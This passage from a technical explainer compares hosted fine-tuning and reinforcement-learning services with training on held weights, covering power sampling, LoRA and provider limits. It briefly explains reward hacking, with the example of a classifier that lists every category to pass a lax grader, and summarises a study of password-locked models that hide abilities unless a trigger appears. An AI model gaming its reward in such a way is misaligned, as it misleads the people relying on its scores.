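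Through an API, all of this takes one request per token. A 1,000-token answer to a 500-token prompt needs 1,000 requests, which take over four minutes at a quarter of a second each. Each request sends the prompt and the answer so far, so the input adds up to about a million tokens. On the user's own hardware, the slowdown is modest. Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1.5 times for the 70B model when the three models ran one after another, and almost none in a trial that ran them in parallel.

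Mitchell and colleagues saved time by letting the small tuned model generate several tokens ahead. The two base models checked the whole block at once, and the software kept the tokens up to the first disagreement. With blocks of eight, this was about 2.5 times as fast as generating one token at a time and produced identical text. Over a network it would also reduce the number of requests, but the API would have to return probabilities for text the user supplies.

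Training the small model specifically for its role can require even more requests. Consistent proxy tuning uses the large model's predictions in the small model's training, so it must query the large model throughout. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) replaces most of these queries with a statistical model that imitates the large model.

### Sharpening the distribution over whole answers

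One theory of reinforcement learning is that it mostly makes a model write more often the good solutions that it could already write occasionally. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same effect without training. They raise the probability of each complete answer x to a power α and draw from the result:

p_sharp(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

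A low temperature sharpens the distribution over each next token, but Karan and Du point out that this is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. For example, a model might begin an answer in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same answer. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to one of three answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2. Sampling at a low temperature uses only the next-token probabilities, so at the equivalent temperature of 0.25 it picks the second beginning 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers picks the first beginning 84% of the time, because that beginning leads to the most likely answer.

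Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing from a distribution when only relative probabilities are available. Their version, called power sampling, works like this:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
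3. The software keeps the new ending with probability A and otherwise goes back to the old one.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

If q is the distribution from which the model writes new endings, the probability of keeping one is

A = min{1, [p(new)^α q(old)] / [p(old)^α q(new)]}

where new and old stand for the two endings after the same beginning. This formula determines what access the method needs. If the model writes its endings at a temperature of 1, q is the same as p, and the fraction becomes (p(new) / p(old))^(α−1). The software then needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. For two endings with log-probabilities of −50.5 and −50, and α = 4, a switch from the second to the first succeeds with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. A switch in the other direction always succeeds.

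Karan and Du got better results by generating the endings at a temperature of 1/α. Most of the formula then cancels, leaving the sum of p(v)^α over every token v in the vocabulary at each position. Computing this sum exactly requires the full distribution, but when α is 4, small probabilities add almost nothing to it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, they contribute 0.1377, and the rest of the vocabulary can add at most 0.0001. A list of the top 20 tokens would nearly always be enough, except where the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

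Power sampling also suits a network connection better than proxy-tuning does, because the software sends one request per ending instead of one per token. The API still has to continue from the middle of an answer and return log-probabilities for all of the reasoning, which closed reasoning models don't do. Karan and Du used open models and compared them with versions trained on maths problems by GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their scores, in percent, include these:

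| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (maths) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 (maths) | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (coding) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

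On MATH500, Qwen gained 25 points, but 19 of them came from lowering the temperature, which many APIs allow with text access alone. The 60-point lead over reinforcement learning in the last row is also misleading, because training on maths had made Phi worse at coding, so almost any sampling method would have beaten it. Power sampling does have one clear advantage. With several tries at each problem, it solved more than reinforcement learning, which had made Qwen's answers more alike.

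The rewriting takes a lot of compute. For an answer of T tokens, with N attempts per block and B tokens per block, the model generates about NT²/(4B) tokens. Answers to MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, so power sampling generated nearly 9 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With the same settings, a 10,000-token answer would need 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks ahead at possible continuations instead of rewriting endings. It reports slightly higher scores than the original on the same tests, including 75.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

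A developer who holds the weights can do the extra computation once, during training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the sharpened distribution is also the ideal result of a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The paper proposes training the model towards that distribution so that it can later answer with the normal amount of computation.

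Two studies from October 2026 are less favourable to power sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, the model scored 13.8% with power sampling, 9.6% with ordinary sampling and 13.3% when it always chose the most likely token. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.0% with both power sampling and ordinary sampling. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

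Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Best-of-n sampling with a suitable grading method reproduced most of their gains. Talwar and colleagues think power sampling works simply because it selects answers to which the model already assigns high probability. A user could do much the same by requesting several complete answers and comparing their log-probabilities, without rewriting endings or seeing alternative tokens.

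## Supervised fine-tuning on a provider's servers

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and decoding methods, a fine-tuning endpoint changes the model. The customer sends examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer calls that copy through the API. The gradients and new weights stay on the provider's servers.

### From a file of examples to a private model

Take the company that sorts complaints into its own categories. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a process that would go like this:

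1. The company writes a file with one example per line, each a complaint with the right category. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The company also keeps some examples out of the file for testing.
2. It uploads the file, picks a model from OpenAI's list and starts the job.
3. OpenAI trains the model. After each epoch, which is one pass through the file, it saves a checkpoint, a version of the model that the company can use.
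4. OpenAI tests the result in 13 safety categories, such as harassment and instructions for illegal acts. If the model fails too many tests in a category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the company which category was the problem.
5. If the model passes, the company puts its ID in API requests in place of the original model's name.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, which is one reason providers restrict it. The provider could also screen the examples before training, since it has the training file.

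The loss is the same as in distillation from text, with the customer's answers in place of the teacher's. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, the customer can choose the batch size or have it set automatically to 0.2% of the examples. With 1,000 examples, the automatic setting would use two per weight update, and three epochs would take 1,500 updates.

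Microsoft doesn't update all the weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original before the first update.

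These small matrices are the adapter. A provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer. A customer who obtained the adapter would have little use for it, because it only describes a change to weights the customer doesn't have.

### What the customer can set

Hosted fine-tuning gives the customer a few settings, while someone who holds the weights can change any part of the training:

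| Part of the training | Hosted endpoint | Held weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model on the provider's list, or the customer's own earlier tuned model | Any checkpoint the developer has published |
| Loss | Next-token loss on the example answers | Any function the user can write |
| Weights to train | The provider decides, sometimes with a setting for adapter size | Any layers, with or without an adapter |
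| Settings | Number of epochs, batch size, learning rate | All of them |
| Checkpoints | The last three epochs at OpenAI and Microsoft | Any step |
| Result | A private model to call | A file to run and copy |

The available settings have limits. Microsoft lets customers set the learning rate only as a multiple of the rate used in the model's original training. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) gives a range of one to five epochs for Amazon's own models. Microsoft also gives customers slight control over the loss by letting them assign a weight of 0 to an answer in a conversation, so the model doesn't train on it. OpenAI and Microsoft also offer direct preference optimisation, a separate method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

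Only the last row of the table follows from keeping the weights private. A provider could let customers choose the layers or the loss and still run everything on its own servers. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Google Cloud considers LoRA cheaper but says full fine-tuning may work better.

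The fixed loss function matters when training damages other abilities. Lu repaired most of the damage to Qwen3-8B's instruction-following with on-policy distillation from the original model. This method needs a score from the original model for every token and a loss built from those scores, and ordinary supervised endpoints offer neither. Their customers can instead change the mix of examples, train for fewer epochs or lower the learning rate.

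### Bringing out what the model can already do

OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, output in a particular format, and cases where a model keeps failing to follow instructions. In all of these, the model already has most of the ability it needs. For example, a model that can already recognize a billing complaint can learn from a few hundred examples how a particular company distinguishes "billing" from "delivery".

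Fine-tuning can produce large gains on a narrow task. In a demonstration by Amazon, the model's vendor, it raised the score of Nova Micro, a small model, from 41.4% to about 97%, according to AWS News. The comparison is with the same model before training, so a better prompt might have achieved part of the gain.

Fine-tuning also saves tokens. If the company no longer needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples in every prompt, a million requests use 2 billion fewer input tokens. However, Microsoft charges an hourly fee for hosting a tuned model whether or not anyone uses it.

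It is hard to measure how much ability training can bring out that prompting misses, because nobody knows what an ordinary model could do at its best. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gets around this by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it is very hard to write a prompt that brings out these abilities, but the researchers know they are there and can check whether further training recovers them.

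A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even if they came from a restricted domain. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. A user with only text access could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability that a short fine-tuning job would reveal. The s1 result also fits the finding that a few demonstrations can be enough, since 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled a student model's score on competition maths.

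The password is artificial, however, and the researchers caution that an ability which prompts fail to bring out for natural reasons may respond differently to training. A model may also lack the ability, in which case 50 examples won't create it. If 50 good examples make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more.

### Teaching new facts

Companies often want a model to know things that happened after its training, or that only they know. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested whether the endpoints of OpenAI and Google could teach this. They tuned five models on four kinds of material:

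- Questions about news stories from September 2024.
- Facts about invented people, such as their weight and occupation.
- Recent changes to medical guidelines.
- Invented new names for functions in scikit-learn, a popular Python library.

They then asked the same questions again to test memorisation, and changed the questions to test whether the model could use what it had learned. For the medical changes, that meant a short case about a patient. For the functions, it meant writing a line of code with the new name. Each score, in percent, is the best from several lengths of training:

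| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, same question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical change, same question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medical change, patient case | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
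| New function name, same question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| New function name, in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The OpenAI models could repeat almost everything they had trained on, except some of the medical changes, but they often failed when the question changed. After learning that the temperature at Dodger Stadium was 103 degrees at the start of a game in September 2024, a model gave the same answer for a date in the future. A model that had learned how much two people weighed was no better at saying which of them was heavier.

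Fine-tuning makes an answer more likely after a particular question, but to use the fact elsewhere, the model has to recall it in contexts that the training file never covered. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder still because the new fact has to displace an old one everywhere it matters. For example, a model trained on thousands of programs containing the function name "chi2" has strong tendencies that the update must override.

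GPT-4o mini did better than the larger GPT-4o on nearly all of these tests. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models memorise new information more easily. The two endpoints may also train their models differently, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI didn't disclose its method.

Google's endpoint failed even at memorisation. The Gemini models mostly kept replying that the invented people did not exist. Wu and colleagues think the tuning was too weak to overcome Google's earlier training, which had taught the models to refuse such questions. Unlike Google's customers, a user with the weights could train harder, or start from a checkpoint from before the refusal training if the developer had published one.

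The changes Wu and colleagues tried did little to improve the results. They varied the number of epochs but otherwise used the default settings, after small trials with other batch sizes and learning rates didn't help. They also tried three other ways of writing the news examples, such as hiding the answer inside a sentence, and all three did worse. They did not train on many different wordings of each fact, which might have helped with reworded questions. More repetition helped a little. The OpenAI models memorised the questions within 10 to 20 epochs but kept improving on the changed versions up to 30, whereas Amazon allows at most five.

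The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current endpoints teach facts. But teaching facts is also hard outside endpoints. Lu had full control over Qwen3-8B, and after fine-tuning on the company's documents it still scored only 36% on questions about them. For most new facts, putting the relevant passage in the prompt remains the obvious first choice, though Wu and colleagues point out that long prompts cost money and models sometimes ignore what the passage says.

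### Which models customers can tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to create fine-tuning jobs. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that haven't called a tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

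OpenAI told developers by email that it made the decision because its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning, according to the software company Tessl. That reason is plausible for customers who tuned a model because it ignored their instructions, but less convincing for those who tune a small model because a large one is too slow or expensive. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a customer with software for real-time interviews asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after running out of ways to improve the prompt.

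That customer's console offered only Gemini 2.5 models for tuning. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), published the same month, reports that Google's documentation also listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Despite the headline, the only Pro model it names is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may list a model before every customer can tune it, so it is unclear how many customers could tune the two newer models.

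Amazon's list is in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Mistral notes in *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* that it no longer actively supports the feature. The table covers only supervised fine-tuning of text models.

| Provider | Newest of its models that customers can tune | Newer or stronger model not on offer for tuning | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Closed to new customers; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | August 2026 |
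| Google | Gemini 2.5 series; reportedly Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open | June 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro | Open | July 2026 |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | GPT-4.1; gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) in preview | GPT-5 | Open | May 2026 |
| Mistral | None with active support | All | Deprecated | August 2026 |

OpenAI's gap is the widest that these dates show. GPT-4.1 came out 17 months before GPT-6 Astra, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the releases between them. An OpenAI customer must therefore choose between training an old model and prompting a new one. For sorting complaints, the old model may still be the better choice. For hard maths or long agent tasks, tuning on a few hundred examples is unlikely to make up for several generations of progress.

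Amazon's gap is smaller, since Nova 2 Lite belongs to the same generation as Nova 2 Pro. Amazon's chief of cloud computing described Lite as the workhorse and Pro as the model for more complex tasks, according to VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge, AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models*. Amazon also lets customers tune one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

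### Can customers fine-tune GPT-5?

Only selected customers can fine-tune GPT-5, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as its example of a model with API access to fine-tuning. They can use only reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* described this service as a private beta for GPT-5 and said OpenAI was working with dozens of customers before a wider release. Microsoft still listed it as a private preview in May 2026.

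In June 2026, OpenAI's guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to remove the original GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026.

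## Reinforcement learning on hosted services and on held weights

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write correct answers. On many tasks, writing a correct answer takes much more work than checking one, such as when running tests is enough to grade a program. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely on this method, and several companies sell it as a service.

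### One training step

A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It compares several answers to the same question with one another. One step on a maths problem might go like this:

1. The model writes four different answers. The software stores them, along with the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. The grader checks each final result and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.
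3. The software works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Backpropagation and a weight update make every token in the first and fourth answers slightly more likely, and every token in the other two slightly less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

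where rᵢ is its reward. The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

The reinforcement learning update is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, if the correct token is the second of three with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient of the loss at the logits is 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is the same if the model samples that token in an answer with an advantage of +1. An advantage of −1 reverses the signs, so the update lowers the token's logit. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a sensible step in a failed solution gets the same negative advantage as the mistake.

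The software often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and by the second update the model has already changed. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio

ρ = p_now / p_when written

If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.25 now, the ratio of new to old is 1.25. Once the ratio passes a set limit, such as 1.2, GRPO stops raising that token's probability until the model has written new answers.

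If all four rewards are 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all four are 1. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that four answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 87.5% when p is 0.5, about 4% when p is 0.01, and zero when p is zero. Generating 16 answers instead of four raises the 4% to 15%, but takes four times the compute. The base model's strength therefore matters a lot. For instance, DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model that already solved 15.6% of AIME problems.

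OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that this training can't raise a success rate of 0%. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends supervised fine-tuning first if rewards stay at zero, and suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they are already above 95%. Customers of OpenAI's public service couldn't use both methods on the same model in June 2026, because OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025.

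Partial credit can also help. If four failed answers score 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, their advantages are about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45, which gives the model something to learn from. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends scores that rise gradually rather than a simple pass or fail. But the model may learn to collect partial credit without ever solving the problem.

The whole loop needs four things from the model:

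- Answers from its current version, since older answers become less useful as it changes.
- The log-probabilities of the tokens in those answers, both when the model wrote them and now.
- Gradients through the model.
- Weight updates, usually dozens to thousands of them.

A user with only text access can get answers from a model but can't update it. If they have a grader, they can still use best-of-n sampling, though they pay for n answers to every question. Training costs more upfront and then improves each individual answer. The company hosting the weights has to compute the gradients and apply the updates, but it can leave almost every other decision to the customer.

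### Supplying a grader for a closed model

OpenAI's service let customers control little beyond the prompts and how answers were scored. A customer uploaded up to 50,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, and any reference answers the grader needed. OpenAI then sampled the answers, ran the grader and updated the model.

In one step of a real job logged in OpenAI's guide, o4-mini generated 501 answers averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each. Sampling the answers took almost four minutes, updating the model took nearly seven, and checking it on the test prompts took under two. At that speed, the job's 20 steps would take about four hours and produce roughly 10,000 answers. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million. A job of this size can fit a reasoning model to a company's task, but it doesn't repeat the training that taught the model to reason.

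Microsoft sells a similar service for OpenAI's models through Foundry, its platform for AI developers. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists several types of grader:

- Text comparison checks whether the answer equals or contains a reference text, or measures how similar the two are.
- A Python program can calculate any score, but it has no network access and must finish within two minutes on one processor core with 2 GB of memory.
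- A model grader asks another language model to score the answer.
- A combined grader puts several scores into one formula.
- An endpoint grader, which was still in preview, sends the answer to the customer's own server for scoring.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from a text comparison that checks the label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half comes from GPT-4o's score for the explanation. An answer with the right label and an explanation scored at 0.75 gets a total reward of 0.875.

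Training reinforces whatever answers the grader scores highly, even if they don't do the task. Suppose the company that sorts complaints uses the text comparison that gives 1 whenever the answer contains the right category. A model that replies to every complaint with all the categories, "billing, delivery, refund", would get a perfect score. Developers call this reward hacking. Microsoft (2026) recommends reading the outputs throughout training, because the scores can improve while the answers get worse.

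Training can also reward lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning leads to the right answer half the time, and the reward then reinforces that reasoning. OpenAI suggests adding more possible answers or asking for short open-ended ones.

Model graders can score work that a program can't check, but they are less consistent than programs. The choice of grader models is also limited. In April 2026, Microsoft added GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions to a list that already included GPT-4o and o3-mini. A customer who trains GPT-5 with one of these graders is therefore using an older model to score its outputs.

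The companies disagree about how far to trust such judgements. Microsoft advises against using reinforcement fine-tuning for style or tone, while OpenAI mentions style as a suitable goal and Amazon mentions creative writing. All three recommend it for tasks with clear answers, such as extracting data, applying complicated rules and writing code that must pass tests.

Customers have few ways to change the algorithm. Microsoft lets them set the number of epochs, the learning rate, the reasoning effort and a multiplier for the compute used to explore answers. Amazon says its algorithm is GRPO, and AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* shows that customers can choose how many answers the model writes per prompt. Customers can't replace the advantage formula or penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version unless the provider adds a setting for it.

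OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the best average reward on the test prompts. A customer can also pause a job to get the current checkpoint, which OpenAI screens for safety before allowing its use. Amazon also gives access to intermediate checkpoints, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

Longer reasoning makes training more expensive, and customers can't fully predict how long it will get, since the model may learn to reason longer to earn higher rewards. OpenAI bills for training time and tokens. At launch, it offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, according to *Fine-tuning updates*. Microsoft automatically pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then keep the latest checkpoint or continue without further limit.

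### Training a model to use tools

An agent's attempt at a task is a sequence of tool calls and results, so training an agent requires a working environment as well as a grader. If a model is learning to fix software, each attempt needs a copy of the code to edit and a way to run the tests. GRPO compares complete attempts at the same task.

OpenAI's guide covers a limited version of training a model to use tools. The customer lists the tools available for each prompt, and the grader can reward the model for calling the right tool with the right inputs. Learning to recover from a failed call is harder, because the model has to receive the tool's real response before it decides what to do next.

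AliciaFrame's *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a version in which the model can call the customer's own tools while it reasons. This version was in private preview for o4-mini and GPT-5 in December 2025. The customer's systems have to handle these calls. If each of the 501 answers in OpenAI's log had involved 20 tool calls, the customer's server would have received about 10,000 calls in under four minutes.

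Microsoft also warns that the model needs tools for every part of the decision. A model that should pass urgent cases to an available colleague needs a tool for checking who is available. If it only has a tool for passing cases on, it can't learn when to use it.

Amazon offers training on multi-step agent tasks through Nova Forge, a service for customising its Nova models, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon Nova*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. The simpler service in Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, runs the customer's grading code as a Lambda function, a small program on Amazon's servers.

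### Controlling the loop through an API

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, splits the work differently. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, and Tinker does the calculations that need the weights. According to documentation from Thinking Machines, the main functions are these:

- `sample` generates text from the current model.
- `forward_backward` takes the customer's data and choice of loss, and computes the gradients.
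- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the weights.

In one GRPO step on Tinker, the customer's own program would call `sample` for four answers, grade them and compute the advantages. It would then send the answers and advantages to `forward_backward`, call `optim_step`, and sample again. The `forward_backward` call also returns the log-probability of every token the customer supplied, as a code example from Thinking Machines shows. The gradients stay on the servers, but the customer decides what the training optimises.

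This removes most of the limits on graders and tools. The grader can use the internet, run for an hour or use input from a person, and the environment can be any software the customer can connect to the training program. rLLM, an open training library, can use Tinker to train a workflow in which one agent solves arithmetic puzzles and another judges the solutions. The user picks the number of attempts per prompt and the formula for the advantages, such as GRPO's.

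Tinker trains only adapters, but customers can download them and use them with any copy of the same open model. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* also describes a full training checkpoint, which includes the optimiser's running averages of past gradients so that training can resume from that point.

Tinker dropped its waiting list in December 2025. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced at the same time that customers could tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters that few of them could have trained on their own machines. Tinker charges per million tokens, according to Sacra's company profile *Thinking Machines*. In July 2026, Thinking Machines added its own model, Inkling, and published the full weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

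Twinkle's *Tinker Client* documents a server with a Tinker-compatible mode, so a customer could move a training program there with few changes. The move is possible because the base models are open. If a closed provider offered Tinker's functions for its own model, customers would get the same control over training but would still depend on that provider for the trained model.

Open weights don't guarantee this much control either. Bedrock customers can train the open models gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, but through the same interface as Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, where the customer supplies prompts and a grader.

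### Running everything on held weights

A user with the weights can run the whole reinforcement learning loop with open software, such as Hugging Face's TRL. They can change the attention layers, mix several losses, save every checkpoint, or stop halfway and return to supervised training. However, they have to find the hardware and keep it running.

| Part of the training | Closed model and customer's grader | Tinker | Held weights |
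|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A few models on the provider's list | Open models on Tinker's list | Any published weights |
| Grader | Types that the provider supports | The customer's own program | The user's own program |
| Tools and environment | Formats that the provider supports | Anything the program can connect to | Anything the program can connect to |
| Algorithm | The provider's, with a few settings | The customer's choice of loss and advantages | Any |
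| Weights to train | The provider decides | Adapter | Adapter or all weights |
| Checkpoints | Best three at OpenAI; intermediate ones at Amazon | Whenever the program saves one | Whenever the program saves one |
| Main cost | Training time or tokens, plus model graders | Tokens | Hardware and staff |
| Result | A private model to call | An adapter to download | A file to run and copy |

Training all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running the model, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. Training an adapter needs only slightly more chips than running the model. A user who can run a model therefore has nearly enough hardware to train an adapter for it, though this is useful only if adapters perform well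 enough.

### Whether an adapter is enough

*LoRA Without Regret* tested this by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each method so that a badly chosen one wouldn't decide the result. Adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the experiment, even at a rank of 1, where each of an adapter's two matrices is a single row or column.

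They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The model improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full training, and results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. With both methods, the model learned to check its work and back out of failed approaches.

The researchers had expected this because reinforcement learning provides so little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn, and the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. By the same reasoning, the information from the 5.3 million answers used to train R1-Zero should fit in a small adapter, but the researchers didn't test this prediction.

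The argument explains why an adapter has enough capacity, but only the experiments show that training finds a good solution. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full training, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters. Customers of a closed service usually can't check which layers the provider trains.

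Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so outside replications are valuable. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* used Qwen3-4B and also found that adapters could match full training when there was little data. In another replication attempt, on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, full training and a rank-1 adapter performed equally well at first, but full training later did better. Rank 1 is an extreme test, and users with enough memory have little reason to go that low.

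LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. This may not matter to someone who wants better results on one task, but it is a reason to test the model on other tasks too, since the reward measures performance only on the training task.

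Adapters also save some computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, estimates that training them takes about 67% of the computation of full training. For each weight matrix, full training does one multiplication in the forward pass and two comparable calculations in the backward pass, one to pass the gradient to earlier layers and one to find the gradient of the weights. Adapter training skips the weight gradient for frozen matrices, which leaves two of the three calculations.

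The adapter restriction on Tinker therefore probably matters little to customers doing short reinforcement-learning runs. It would matter more for training on very large datasets, such as teaching a model a large new body of knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret* confirms earlier findings that adapters learn less efficiently on such datasets.

### What hosted training has achieved

Most of the reported gains from hosted reinforcement fine-tuning come from the companies that offer it. OpenAI said that Accordance, a tax and accounting software company that was an early user of its service, saw a 40% increase in performance. Amazon announced its service in December 2025 with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). Amazon's documentation later changed the figure to "up to 66% on average", which is hard to interpret.

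Neither percentage is very informative without the starting score. A 66% relative gain could be a rise from 50% to 83% or from 3% to 5%. There are few independent tests of these services like the one Wu and colleagues ran on supervised endpoints. A useful test would compare the tuned model with the newest model the customer could prompt without tuning, and with an automatic search for better prompts, which needs only text access.

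The evidence for reinforcement learning as a method is stronger than the evidence for any particular service. DeepSeek's R1-Zero results and the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* used models that other researchers can download and train. But the researchers in both cases had full control of the training loop, so a customer can't infer from their results how well a service that offers a fixed algorithm with a few settings will work.

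### Composer, a product built on open weights

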